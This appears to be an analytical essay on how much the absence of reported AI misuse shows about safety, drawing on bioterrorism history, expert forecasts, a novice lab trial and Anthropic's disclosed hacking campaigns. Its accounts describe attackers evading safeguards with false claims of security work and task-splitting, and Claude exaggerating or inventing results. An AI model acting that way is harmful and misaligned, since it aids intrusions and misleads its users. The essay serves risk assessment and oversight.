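Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. Article 73 sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads "directly or indirectly" to harms such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition doesn't mention misuse by users, but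 "indirectly" could cover misuse that leads to one of these harms. If a classifier blocked a request for help with a weapon, the request would not count as a serious incident.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law mainly covers misuse that has already caused a catastrophe, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Ordinary fraud and extortion fall far below this threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which uses broadly similar definitions, will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027.

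Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring reports only for clearly defined, severe events, because a broad duty could overwhelm the authorities with poor reports. Reporting attempts, near misses and smaller cases would remain voluntary, although these are the cases most likely to show that a model can help with something worse.

The deadlines also start only when the developer knows about the incident. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 27 August, 69 days after the break-in instead of 83. Reports to a government do not have to become public either. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so a developer could meet every deadline and a researcher searching public records could still find nothing.

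## How rarely anyone attempts catastrophic misuse

If someone used an AI model to start an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, everyone would notice the epidemic. Investigators might mistake it for a natural outbreak or never learn that a model had helped, but anyone can confirm that no known attack has led to an epidemic on that scale. The absence of completed attacks of this size is weak evidence of safety mainly because hardly anyone attempts them. The expected number of events from a dangerous model, *a*, is therefore tiny, so premise 4 fails even if detection is nearly perfect.

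More people prepare attacks than carry them out, but covert preparation can go undetected because someone who studies a poison for a year and never uses it leaves no victims. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the example of ricin, a plant toxin. Public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the public record contains about 3% of them. Worrying biological research on a developer's service, such as the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, is likewise evidence about possible preparation, not about how often anyone attacks.

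### The record since 1900

For *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) searched open sources for every twentieth-century case in which terrorists, criminals or covert state agents had used, acquired, threatened to use or taken an interest in biological agents. The 2001 revision covers 269 alleged cases. Terrorists were the suspects in 54, and Carus could confirm only 27 of those. Thirteen of the 27 were threats or hoaxes, and in six more the group had shown interest but obtained nothing. Eight groups acquired an agent, and five of them used it or tried to.

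Only one of the five is known to have made anybody ill. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to keep local people from voting in an election. About 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. The first official account of the attack appeared only in 1997.

Later counts vary with what they include. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* lists 565 events involving non-state groups from 1990 to 2020, of which 123 involved biological agents and more than 400 involved chemical ones. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, about one a year, and notes that such lists include many hoaxes and threats.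 The only one of the 42 that killed anyone was the series of anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, which killed five people.

Chemical attacks are more common. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counts 353 attacks, or about seven a year. In the best-known attack, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* puts the number of people injured at 5,500.

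None of the attacks described here started an epidemic.

### Why most attempts failed

Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and far more resources than most terrorists. Its members included people with training in microbiology, and Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. It tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but Carus found no evidence that it had produced any working pathogen or toxin. One plausible explanation is that its equipment wasn't sterile.

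Carus concludes that some people have certainly wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the ability. The two founders of a group called R.I.S.E., for example, wanted to kill most of the human race so that mankind could start again.

Many terrorists don't aim to cause a catastrophe. They may want publicity for a cause, and an infectious disease would also kill their own supporters. Bombs and guns are also easier to use than a pathogen. Even so, attacks with conventional weapons often kill nobody. Righetti reports that in the Global Terrorism Database, which covers attacks of all kinds, only 25% of attacks in Europe and 11% of those in the United States killed anyone.

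People who do want a biological weapon usually fail to get one. In another database that Righetti uses, 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological agent on their own obtained it. He thinks such figures are probably too high, because successes are easier to observe than failures. Most of these agents also couldn't have caused an epidemic, which requires an infectious pathogen and much more skill.

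This history doesn't imply that a capable model would be harmless. If groups failed because they lacked skill, a model that supplied the skill would remove that obstacle. It might also lead more people to try. Righetti points out that someone who expects a weapon to take a year and have a 1% chance of working is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. A more capable model can therefore raise both the number of attempts and their success rate, and *a* rises with the product of the two.

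The number of attempts can change for other reasons too. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A single successful attack with a pathogen might inspire imitators, and a rate estimated from a century of failures would then soon be too low.

### Estimates of the risk

Righetti estimates the risk from lone attackers, meaning individuals or groups of up to five. He starts by estimating that about 89,000 people worldwide could make a virus as complex as influenza without being stopped. He then estimates how many would try in a given year, at 0.3 per million for biologists with laboratory doctorates and 0.03 per million for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Publicly listed attempts to assassinate American presidents come to about 0.1 per million Americans a year, so he thinks people in most of the categories he considers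 are less likely to try to start an epidemic than Americans are to try to assassinate their president.

These numbers imply about a 1% chance of an attack each year. He expects roughly one attack in five to cause an epidemic, defined as more than 10,000 deaths, which puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.15%. If AI could coach people well in both laboratory work and planning, he estimates that about 981,000 people could make the virus and that the annual risk would rise to 1.0%. He is very unsure of both risk estimates, with ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%. Even at the 1.0% risk, one epidemic per five attacks implies only about one attack every 20 years.

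The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger exercise from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people who had done well in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached some capability.

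The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year at baseline, and at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, gives the same 1.5% figure for several of the other capabilities. Most participants expected models to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025.

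The risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now, because the experts may have assumed that a model with such a score would be equally useful to a beginner in a laboratory. They also thought that safeguards could remove most of the extra risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, their median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if developers also guarded against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

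### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose an observer can't decide whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5% and considers both equally likely. A year then passes without an epidemic of this kind. The probability of such a year is 99.7% at the lower rate and 98.5% at the higher one, so the likelihood ratio is

0.985 / 0.997 ≈ 0.988.

The odds of the higher rate fall by about 1.2%, and its probability goes from 50% to 49.7%. Each further year lowers those odds by the same proportion, so after *n* years in total the odds in favour of the lower rate are (0.997 / 0.985)^n to 1.

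| Quiet years | Odds in favour of the lower rate | Probability of the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 49.7% |
| 3 | 1.04 to 1 | 49.1% |
| 10 | 1.13 to 1 | 47% |
| 91 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 247 | 20 to 1 | 5% |

About 91 quiet years would make the lower rate three times as likely as the higher one, and about 247 would make it 20 times as likely. These figures assume that people would notice every epidemic and recognise that humans had caused it, and that the rate would stay the same throughout. Without either assumption, the quiet years are even less informative.

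The two rates are judgements rather than measurements, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. If both were ten times as high, at 3% and 15%, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would still take about 23 years. A developer who wanted to prove the value of safeguards this way would have to distinguish the experts' rate of 1.25% without safeguards from their rate of 0.4% with them. Reaching the same odds would then take about 350 years.

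An epidemic is five times as probable at the higher rate, so a single one would cancel the evidence from about 133 years without one. But it would be irresponsible to wait for that kind of evidence.

Fraud is different because people attempt it all the time. If 1,000 groups a month used a model for fraud and the provider caught only 1% of them, it would still expect to see ten cases a month, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. By contrast, if the annual risk of an epidemic were 1.5%, an observer who never missed one would still have a 22% chance of seeing none in a century. A month without observed fraud would therefore be stronger evidence for a provider with poor monitoring than a century without epidemics would be for a perfect observer. The same applies to ordinary cybercrime, such as phishing and password theft.

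A developer can find out fairly quickly whether a new safeguard reduces fraud, provided the fraudsters haven't simply found a way to hide. But it can't assume the result applies to weapons, because fraudsters need fluent text and working software, while someone trying to grow a virus needs help with laboratory work, and different classifiers cover the two kinds of misuse.

### Years of capable models without a catastrophe

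People who think the danger is exaggerated can give more weight to the absence of known catastrophic misuse. Capable models have been on sale for years, and safeguards can't fully explain that absence, because people can also run open-weight models in private. If these models made a catastrophe much easier to cause, someone who wanted to cause one might have succeeded by now. Nobody is known to have done so, so skeptics can argue that the models add little risk or that other barriers have prevented a catastrophe.

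In 2024 much of this debate was about marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other tools. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on whether models increase biological risk and found that the studies were at an early stage, and often speculative or limited in their methods and transparency. These weaknesses were a fair reason to distrust confident claims of danger, but they don't show that the danger is small, just as the undersized trials Altman and Bland discussed didn't show that two treatments were equal.

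Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general argument on AI Snake Oil in the same year. *AI safety is not a model property* compares trying to make a model that nobody can misuse with trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Whether a model's answer leads to harm depends on who asks for it and what stands in their way. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket claim, because it sometimes makes sense to build protections into the model and sometimes into the system around it.

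Narayanan and Kapoor's view helps the defence because it can explain years without catastrophe even if the models have dangerous knowledge. An attacker must also want to kill large numbers of strangers, get materials, work safely and avoid the police. This seems to me the best explanation of the record so far, and it fits what Carus found about the century before chatbots. But it doesn't support calling any particular model safe. The experts Righetti interviewed described several imperfect barriers rather than a single one that blocks every attempt, and removing two barriers can add more risk than the sum of removing each alone.

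The record is strong evidence against the most alarming predictions. If open-weight models created a 50% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would be only a 12.5% chance of three years without one. An observer who was evenly divided between that estimate and an annual risk of 0.3% should now give the 50% estimate about an 11% chance of being right. But if the annual risk is 1.5%, the chance of three years without a catastrophe is about 96%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only an annual risk above 63%. A defender can therefore use it to refute a prediction of imminent disaster, but not the median expert's forecast.

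Most of the years also provide less evidence, because the models available then were weaker. The experts' 1.5% depended on a capability that no model was known to have until o3 in April 2025. Even if that rate had applied from then on, 18 months without a catastrophe, to October 2026, would lower the odds that it is correct by only 1.8%. The relevant period is probably shorter for open-weight models. If they trail closed models by four to eight months in virology, as estimates suggest they do in general ability, they reached o3's level between August and December 2025.

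Attackers also need time. In forecasts that Righetti uses, a person with a bachelor's degree in science has a 0.8% chance of succeeding in making a virus after three months of work and a 7% chance after a year. He would expect about 63% of this group's successes to come from people who work for at least a year. A model might shorten the work, but many projects that began when o3 came out would have had no result before the spring of 2026.

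### A laboratory trial with novices

An experiment better supports the claim that other barriers are holding. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its known genetic sequence, but participants used a harmless substitute. They had no instructors and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

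The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The models included o3 and Claude Opus 4 from the start, and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks. People who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

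The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

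The trial has a great advantage over years of public use as evidence for the argument from a clean record, because all 77 people in the group with models were given the goal and the equipment, and the researchers could see who succeeded. The trial therefore included the attempts assumed in premise 4, and most of them failed even though no classifiers blocked the models' answers. This is real evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks.

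The trial is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people succeeded in either group that the result is compatible with anything from the models having cut the success rate by three-quarters to their having multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% in the two groups. At the rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

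Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. In a pooled analysis not planned in advance, the researchers' best estimate was that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. People who get further in eight weeks might finish in a year, but the trial was too short to test this.

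Participants in the trial also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the steps into a single project, all parts of a real project where a model might help or an attacker might fail. They were beginners, mostly undergraduates, while Righetti attributes much of the present risk to experts. A model that didn't help a student might still save a trained biologist months of work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models, which have improved since August 2025.

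*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they knew them. The median forecaster expected 12% of participants without models and 27% of those with models to complete the core tasks. The virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Experts overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory, although they had underestimated how soon a model would pass a written virology test.

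After learning the results of the eight-week laboratory study, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the risk of a major outbreak caused by humans in 2028, including laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Their median forecast fell by a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most left their forecast unchanged or lowered it, though nine people raised theirs. A year without an epidemic should have a much smaller effect on an observer who thinks annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% are equally likely. That observer's average estimate should fall from 0.9% to 0.896%, a relative drop of less than half of one per cent.

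A trial can also give warning before anyone is harmed. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak then rose to 0.7%.

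## The AI-assisted intrusions disclosed in 2025

People try to break into computer networks every day, and several AI companies employ investigators to look for hackers among their users, so an absence of observed misuse should be stronger evidence of safety for hacking than for biological weapons. Until the summer of 2025, these companies had reported many hackers using their models but no large attack that depended on a model. In August and November, Anthropic disclosed two campaigns in which Claude had done much of the hacking. With these disclosures, we can compare what the public knew on a given day with what hackers were already doing.

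### Reports of limited gains, 2024 to June 2025

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate documents and fix code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) stated that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for such work, and that this agreed with earlier tests of GPT-4 that the company had run with outside security experts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reported no "significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely".

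Google reached a similar view a year later. Its *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025, examined how state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. The report found that the groups were working faster but found no new capabilities, and called AI "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". The few hackers who tried to jailbreak Gemini mostly pasted in prompts they had found online, and failed.

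OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten operations. In one, a Russian-speaking programmer built malicious software with ChatGPT's help and opened a new account for each small improvement. OpenAI connected the accounts anyway and thought it had stopped the operation early. It also found no evidence that hackers linked to China had gained abilities they couldn't have got from public sources.

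These companies claimed only that they hadn't seen certain events, such as a significant attack or a new capability, not that hackers weren't misusing AI. They could have missed such events. Microsoft and Google both started from groups they already knew, so their searches were unlikely to find a criminal whom nobody was tracking. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups and passed signs of their activity to OpenAI, while Google searched for known state-backed groups among Gemini's users. Google's findings covered only the Gemini web application, where the model answers questions, and excluded agents, which are programs that let a model run commands itself. Investigators could read what hackers asked for but often couldn't see what they did with the answers. In June, OpenAI conceded that it couldn't independently assess whether a group of job-fraud schemes had succeeded.

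Google's investigators were looking for new capabilities, so they also gave less weight to the labour that AI saves, although they had noticed that it let hackers work faster and at higher volume. They expected hackers to adopt the agents then appearing, so they did not assume premise 6, that conditions would stay as they were.

### The extortion campaign

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal it calls GTG-2002 had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, but Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

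Anthropic gave no figure for Claude's share of the work, but it was evidently large. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal get into them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen files. It used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal had given Claude standing instructions, including a false claim to be testing security under contract, but let it make many decisions, such as which data to take. When some of Claude's first attempts to hide malicious programs from antivirus software failed, it suggested other methods.

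Anthropic's investigators found the campaign through "ad hoc threat hunting", which normally means looking for suspicious activity without waiting for an alarm. They banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this type of activity, and gave technical details to partners.

Anthropic had found another campaign in the same way. A Chinese hacking operation had used Claude against targets in Vietnam for nine months and appeared to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases.

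### The spying campaign

The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November was more automated. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The hackers chose the targets, and their software divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked like ordinary security work on its own, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. They stepped in mainly to approve important steps, such as breaking into a system or using stolen passwords to go further, and to decide which data to keep.

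Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of the requests. At the busiest times, several requests arrived every second. Two examples in Anthropic's account allow a rough check of the estimate. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. In both, the person accounted for at most about 14% of the combined time.

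Claude also made mistakes that hindered the hackers, often exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing results. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. During its investigation, the company banned accounts as it found them, alerted the authorities and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. It then improved its classifiers for hacking and began work on detecting automated attacks earlier. Banning the accounts couldn't undo all the harm, because the hackers appear to have given other teams their access to some networks.

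Anthropic named Claude Code in its accounts of both campaigns but didn't say which Claude model the tool was running. Outsiders therefore can't compare the campaigns with what Anthropic had written about hacking in that model's system card.

### Doubts about the evidence

Some security researchers doubted the November account. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic had not published technical traces of the attack, such as network addresses, which security companies often release so that others can look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get so much autonomous work out of models that give other users refusals and nonsense.

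Anthropic had already acknowledged the nonsense, and its September 2026 threat report includes technical traces for several newer campaigns. But these traces don't let anyone outside the company check the number of intrusions in 2025 or Claude's share of the work.

Even if the 80% to 90% estimate is accurate, it is hard to interpret, because software can carry out most of the steps in an attack without supplying most of the skill. Hackers have long used programs that send thousands of requests automatically. The spies also relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools, and their own software mostly connected Claude to those tools. If they could have run the same attacks with conventional scripts, Claude saved them a great deal of labour but gave them few new abilities.

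This dispute is mostly about uplift. If someone used Claude in even a few real intrusions, the campaign was misuse however much of the work Claude did, but a smaller share would make it weaker evidence that Claude had a dangerous capability. A less dramatic case in Anthropic's August report may be more informative about uplift. A criminal based in Britain was selling ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have written the encryption without Claude. If that is right, the uplift was considerable, even though the ransomware was of a familiar kind.

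### The public record on 1 August 2025

Someone assessing the danger of AI-assisted hacking on 1 August 2025 using only public sources would have found the reports of limited gains and the July news of LameHug, the program that had a Qwen model write its commands. Neither described a model carrying out most of an intrusion. The table shows what Anthropic disclosed later.

| Operation | Position on 1 August 2025 | How Anthropic found it | Disclosure |
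|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Under way or recently over | Ad hoc threat hunting | 27 August 2025 |
| Nine-month campaign in Vietnam | At least eight months since it began | Ad hoc threat hunting | 27 August 2025 |
| Sale of ransomware written with Claude | On sale since at least January | Not stated | 27 August 2025 |
| North Korean hackers' attempt to open accounts | Blocked in October 2024 | Automatic checks | 27 August 2025 |
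| Spying on about 30 organisations | Start date unknown | Sustained activity triggered detection | 13 November 2025 |

Anthropic gave no dates for the campaign in Vietnam, but a nine-month campaign disclosed on 27 August must have begun by late November 2024, before Google published its January report. This doesn't contradict Google's findings, which were about Gemini. But a reader who took them as a description of AI-assisted hacking in general would have been wrong.

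In October 2024, Anthropic's automatic checks banned two of four accounts that North Korean hackers had just created, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. Anthropic disclosed this ten months later, so for most of a year the public record understated both the misuse of Claude and how well some of its safeguards worked.

The absence of reports was more misleading to observers who ignored the reporting delay. As an invented example, suppose an observer started with a 50% probability that Claude was dangerous in this way, and expected a dangerous Claude to have led to two detectable campaigns by 1 August. If they ignored the delay, seeing no reports would lower that probability to 12%. If they assumed that only a fifth of the detectable campaigns would have been reported by then, it would fall only to 40%, and they would have had much less reason to be surprised on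 27 August.

The choice of date is unfair to the argument, because anyone can work backwards from a disclosure to a date when misuse had occurred but had not been disclosed. The argument does better in February 2024, when Microsoft reported seeing no significant attacks. None of the later reports discussed here dates a large intrusion carried out mainly by AI to before then, so there may well have been no significant attacks for Microsoft to see.

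Models then improved quickly. In its November announcement, Anthropic cited evaluations in which models' hacking abilities had doubled in six months. If that rate had held from February 2024 to August 2025, those abilities would have increased eightfold. Anyone who relied on the early 2024 statements in August 2025 was therefore assuming premise 6 when it was probably false.

OpenAI's October 2025 update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, reported "no evidence of new tactics" and found that the company's models had given hackers no novel offensive capabilities. Scripps News quoted Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, as saying that every case showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities." By then Anthropic had investigated the spying campaign but had not yet disclosed it.

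OpenAI's statement was still probably true, because it concerned ChatGPT and the spies were using Claude. Even if they had used ChatGPT, OpenAI might have described the campaign similarly, because the tools and tactics were familiar, although the attacks now required little human work. A company that tracks only new capabilities can therefore truthfully report finding none while attacks become easier to carry out and more frequent.

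### Whether monitoring worked

A developer could cite the same events as evidence that its monitoring works. Anthropic found both campaigns itself, cut off the attackers and shared its findings. The spies broke into only a handful of about 30 targets. When attackers use a model at every stage, its provider can also observe every stage, as OpenAI pointed out about the job-fraud schemes it had stopped. On this view, there were no reports in July mainly because investigators were still working, and the later disclosures show that serious misuse does get discovered.

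The disclosures do support the claim that monitoring reduced the harm, because a criminal who loses access to Claude can't use it on the next victim unless they open another account. But it is hard to tell how much harm Anthropic prevented, partly because nobody knows how many campaigns it missed. Anthropic stopped the extortion only after the criminal had stolen data from several organisations, and the campaign in Vietnam lasted nine months. The spies' low success rate may owe more to Claude's mistakes and the victims' defences than to Anthropic's.

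Ad hoc hunting is a further reason for caution because discoveries depend on an investigator choosing to examine the right accounts. A month without discoveries may only mean that investigators were examining other accounts. Anthropic has since added automatic detection based on these cases. Finding no similar campaigns after August 2025 would therefore be better evidence than finding none before then, although an attacker using an unfamiliar method could still go unnoticed.

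So Anthropic can fairly claim that its monitoring did some good, but this doesn't justify any inference that someone might have drawn on 1 August from the absence of reports to what Claude could do. Anthropic later caught the hackers, which makes that inference look worse because it confirms that Claude could do a large part of their work.

### What happened in 2026

Many others have since adopted the method used in the 2025 campaigns. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic writes that the method it had described in November 2025 had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state-backed spies and criminals to politically motivated individuals. Free software now reproduces much of what the earlier spies had to build for themselves. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they show the range of actors using the method but not what share of hackers use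 it.

GTG-20006, Anthropic's name for the Russian-linked group that used Claude at every stage of its operations, targeted more than 20 organisations. It took email records from at least eight and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from an authority in North Africa. The group also had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, alter the malware until it went undetected. This could make victims' reports a weaker check on developers' records of misuse, because victims can't report intrusions they don't detect.

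Other investigators had seen part of this operation. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account, Microsoft described the same method of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi. This case therefore has more independent support than the 2025 spying campaign had.

The attacks by the suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, some of whom used stolen keys, show how much faster data theft has become. After breaking into one software company, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, they used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

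By 2026 hackers were also using Claude to find new weaknesses. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock. They confirmed several in their own laboratory, and in one month they found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment. The earlier reports described no such gains. If Anthropic's description is accurate, AI was no longer just speeding up work that hackers already knew how to do.

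Google's public statements changed too, though less sharply. In November, Google (2025) reported that in the past year attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive and had begun using novel AI-enabled malware in live operations. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence Group, contrasted this with the January report, in which attackers were mostly using Gemini to save time. Google wrote in its report on the last months of 2025 that it had still not seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

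These statements are consistent but rule out different things. In January 2025 Google had seen no novel capabilities, while a year later it had seen no breakthrough that changed the whole field. A reader who remembers only that Google found nothing decisive either time would miss how much it found in between. Developers could avoid this confusion by defining the kind of misuse, K, in advance and using the same definition in every report.

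Google also described an attacker who planned widespread use of an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by finding the exploit first. OpenAI emphasised in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that attackers combine AI with ordinary tools and may use several models in one operation. A company that sees only part of such an operation may reasonably judge that its own model added little, even if the models together added a lot.

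In its 2026 report, Anthropic made the narrower claim that it had found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, and it credited the models' safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful work. This could be right, but public reports in mid-2025 also mentioned no large AI-run intrusions, shortly before Anthropic disclosed several. The claim would be more convincing if Anthropic also published how many hackers had tried to use these models and what happened to them.

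A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. This is a little evidence that the restrictions on that model worked, and it is better evidence than an absence of reports would be, because someone capable clearly wanted access and didn't get it. But it comes from only one attacker, whom Anthropic noticed.

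### From hacking to rarer and graver misuse

The hacking cases are most useful as evidence about how people interpret clean records. Investigators made careful statements about particular services, groups and kinds of gain, which others could easily apply to AI in general. People could misread reports on biological misuse in the same way. The attackers in both 2025 campaigns relied on claiming to do legitimate security work, and someone seeking a biological weapon could similarly claim to be developing a vaccine.

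The mistaken belief that AI gave hackers only small gains could not last long after models improved, because there were so many hacking attempts. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month, though that count includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking. Biological attacks are so rare that an equally mistaken belief about them could last for decades.

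A provider also sees much more of a hacking campaign than of work on a pathogen. When an agent breaks into a network, the provider receives a request for each step, and at the busiest times the spies sent several requests a second. Someone working on a pathogen might ask a few dozen questions over several months and do everything else in a laboratory, where the provider can't see it. Anthropic's success in catching hackers therefore doesn't show that it would catch this person.

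Other differences make biological misuse harder for the attacker. When Claude gave the spies a password that didn't work, they could discover the mistake almost immediately and try something else. A novice who follows wrong advice in a laboratory may lose weeks and may not be able to tell which step went wrong. Models often supplied wrong DNA sequences in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Hackers also need no cell cultures or laboratory equipment, and they can easily repeat a successful attack on another target. The rapid spread of AI-run hacking in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that biological misuse will spread at a similar speed.

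## The biological research cases disclosed in September 2026

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. To its knowledge, no private company of any kind had published such evidence about its own platform before. Until then, anyone who relied on companies' own disclosures would have found no evidence of this kind of misuse.

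### What the earlier silence meant

The clean record showed little about what users were doing, because developers had evidence they hadn't published. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. It says it notifies them when it finds a credible real-world danger.

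OpenAI's staff kept finding problematic answers after the company released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The Journal also found that people had made similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. The companies therefore had something to report, although much of this comes from unnamed current and former employees, and some of the people asking may only have been curious.

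If a company would have kept such cases private anyway, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of whether they occurred. If there was a 5% chance that it would publish a serious case, its silence would lower an observer's probability that such cases existed only from 50% to 48.7%.

Anthropic had found at least four of its five cases by the end of May, more than three months before it published them. When it finished investigating one of them in May, it told government authorities and the other affected AI companies. Some officials therefore knew about a case that was missing from the public record until September.

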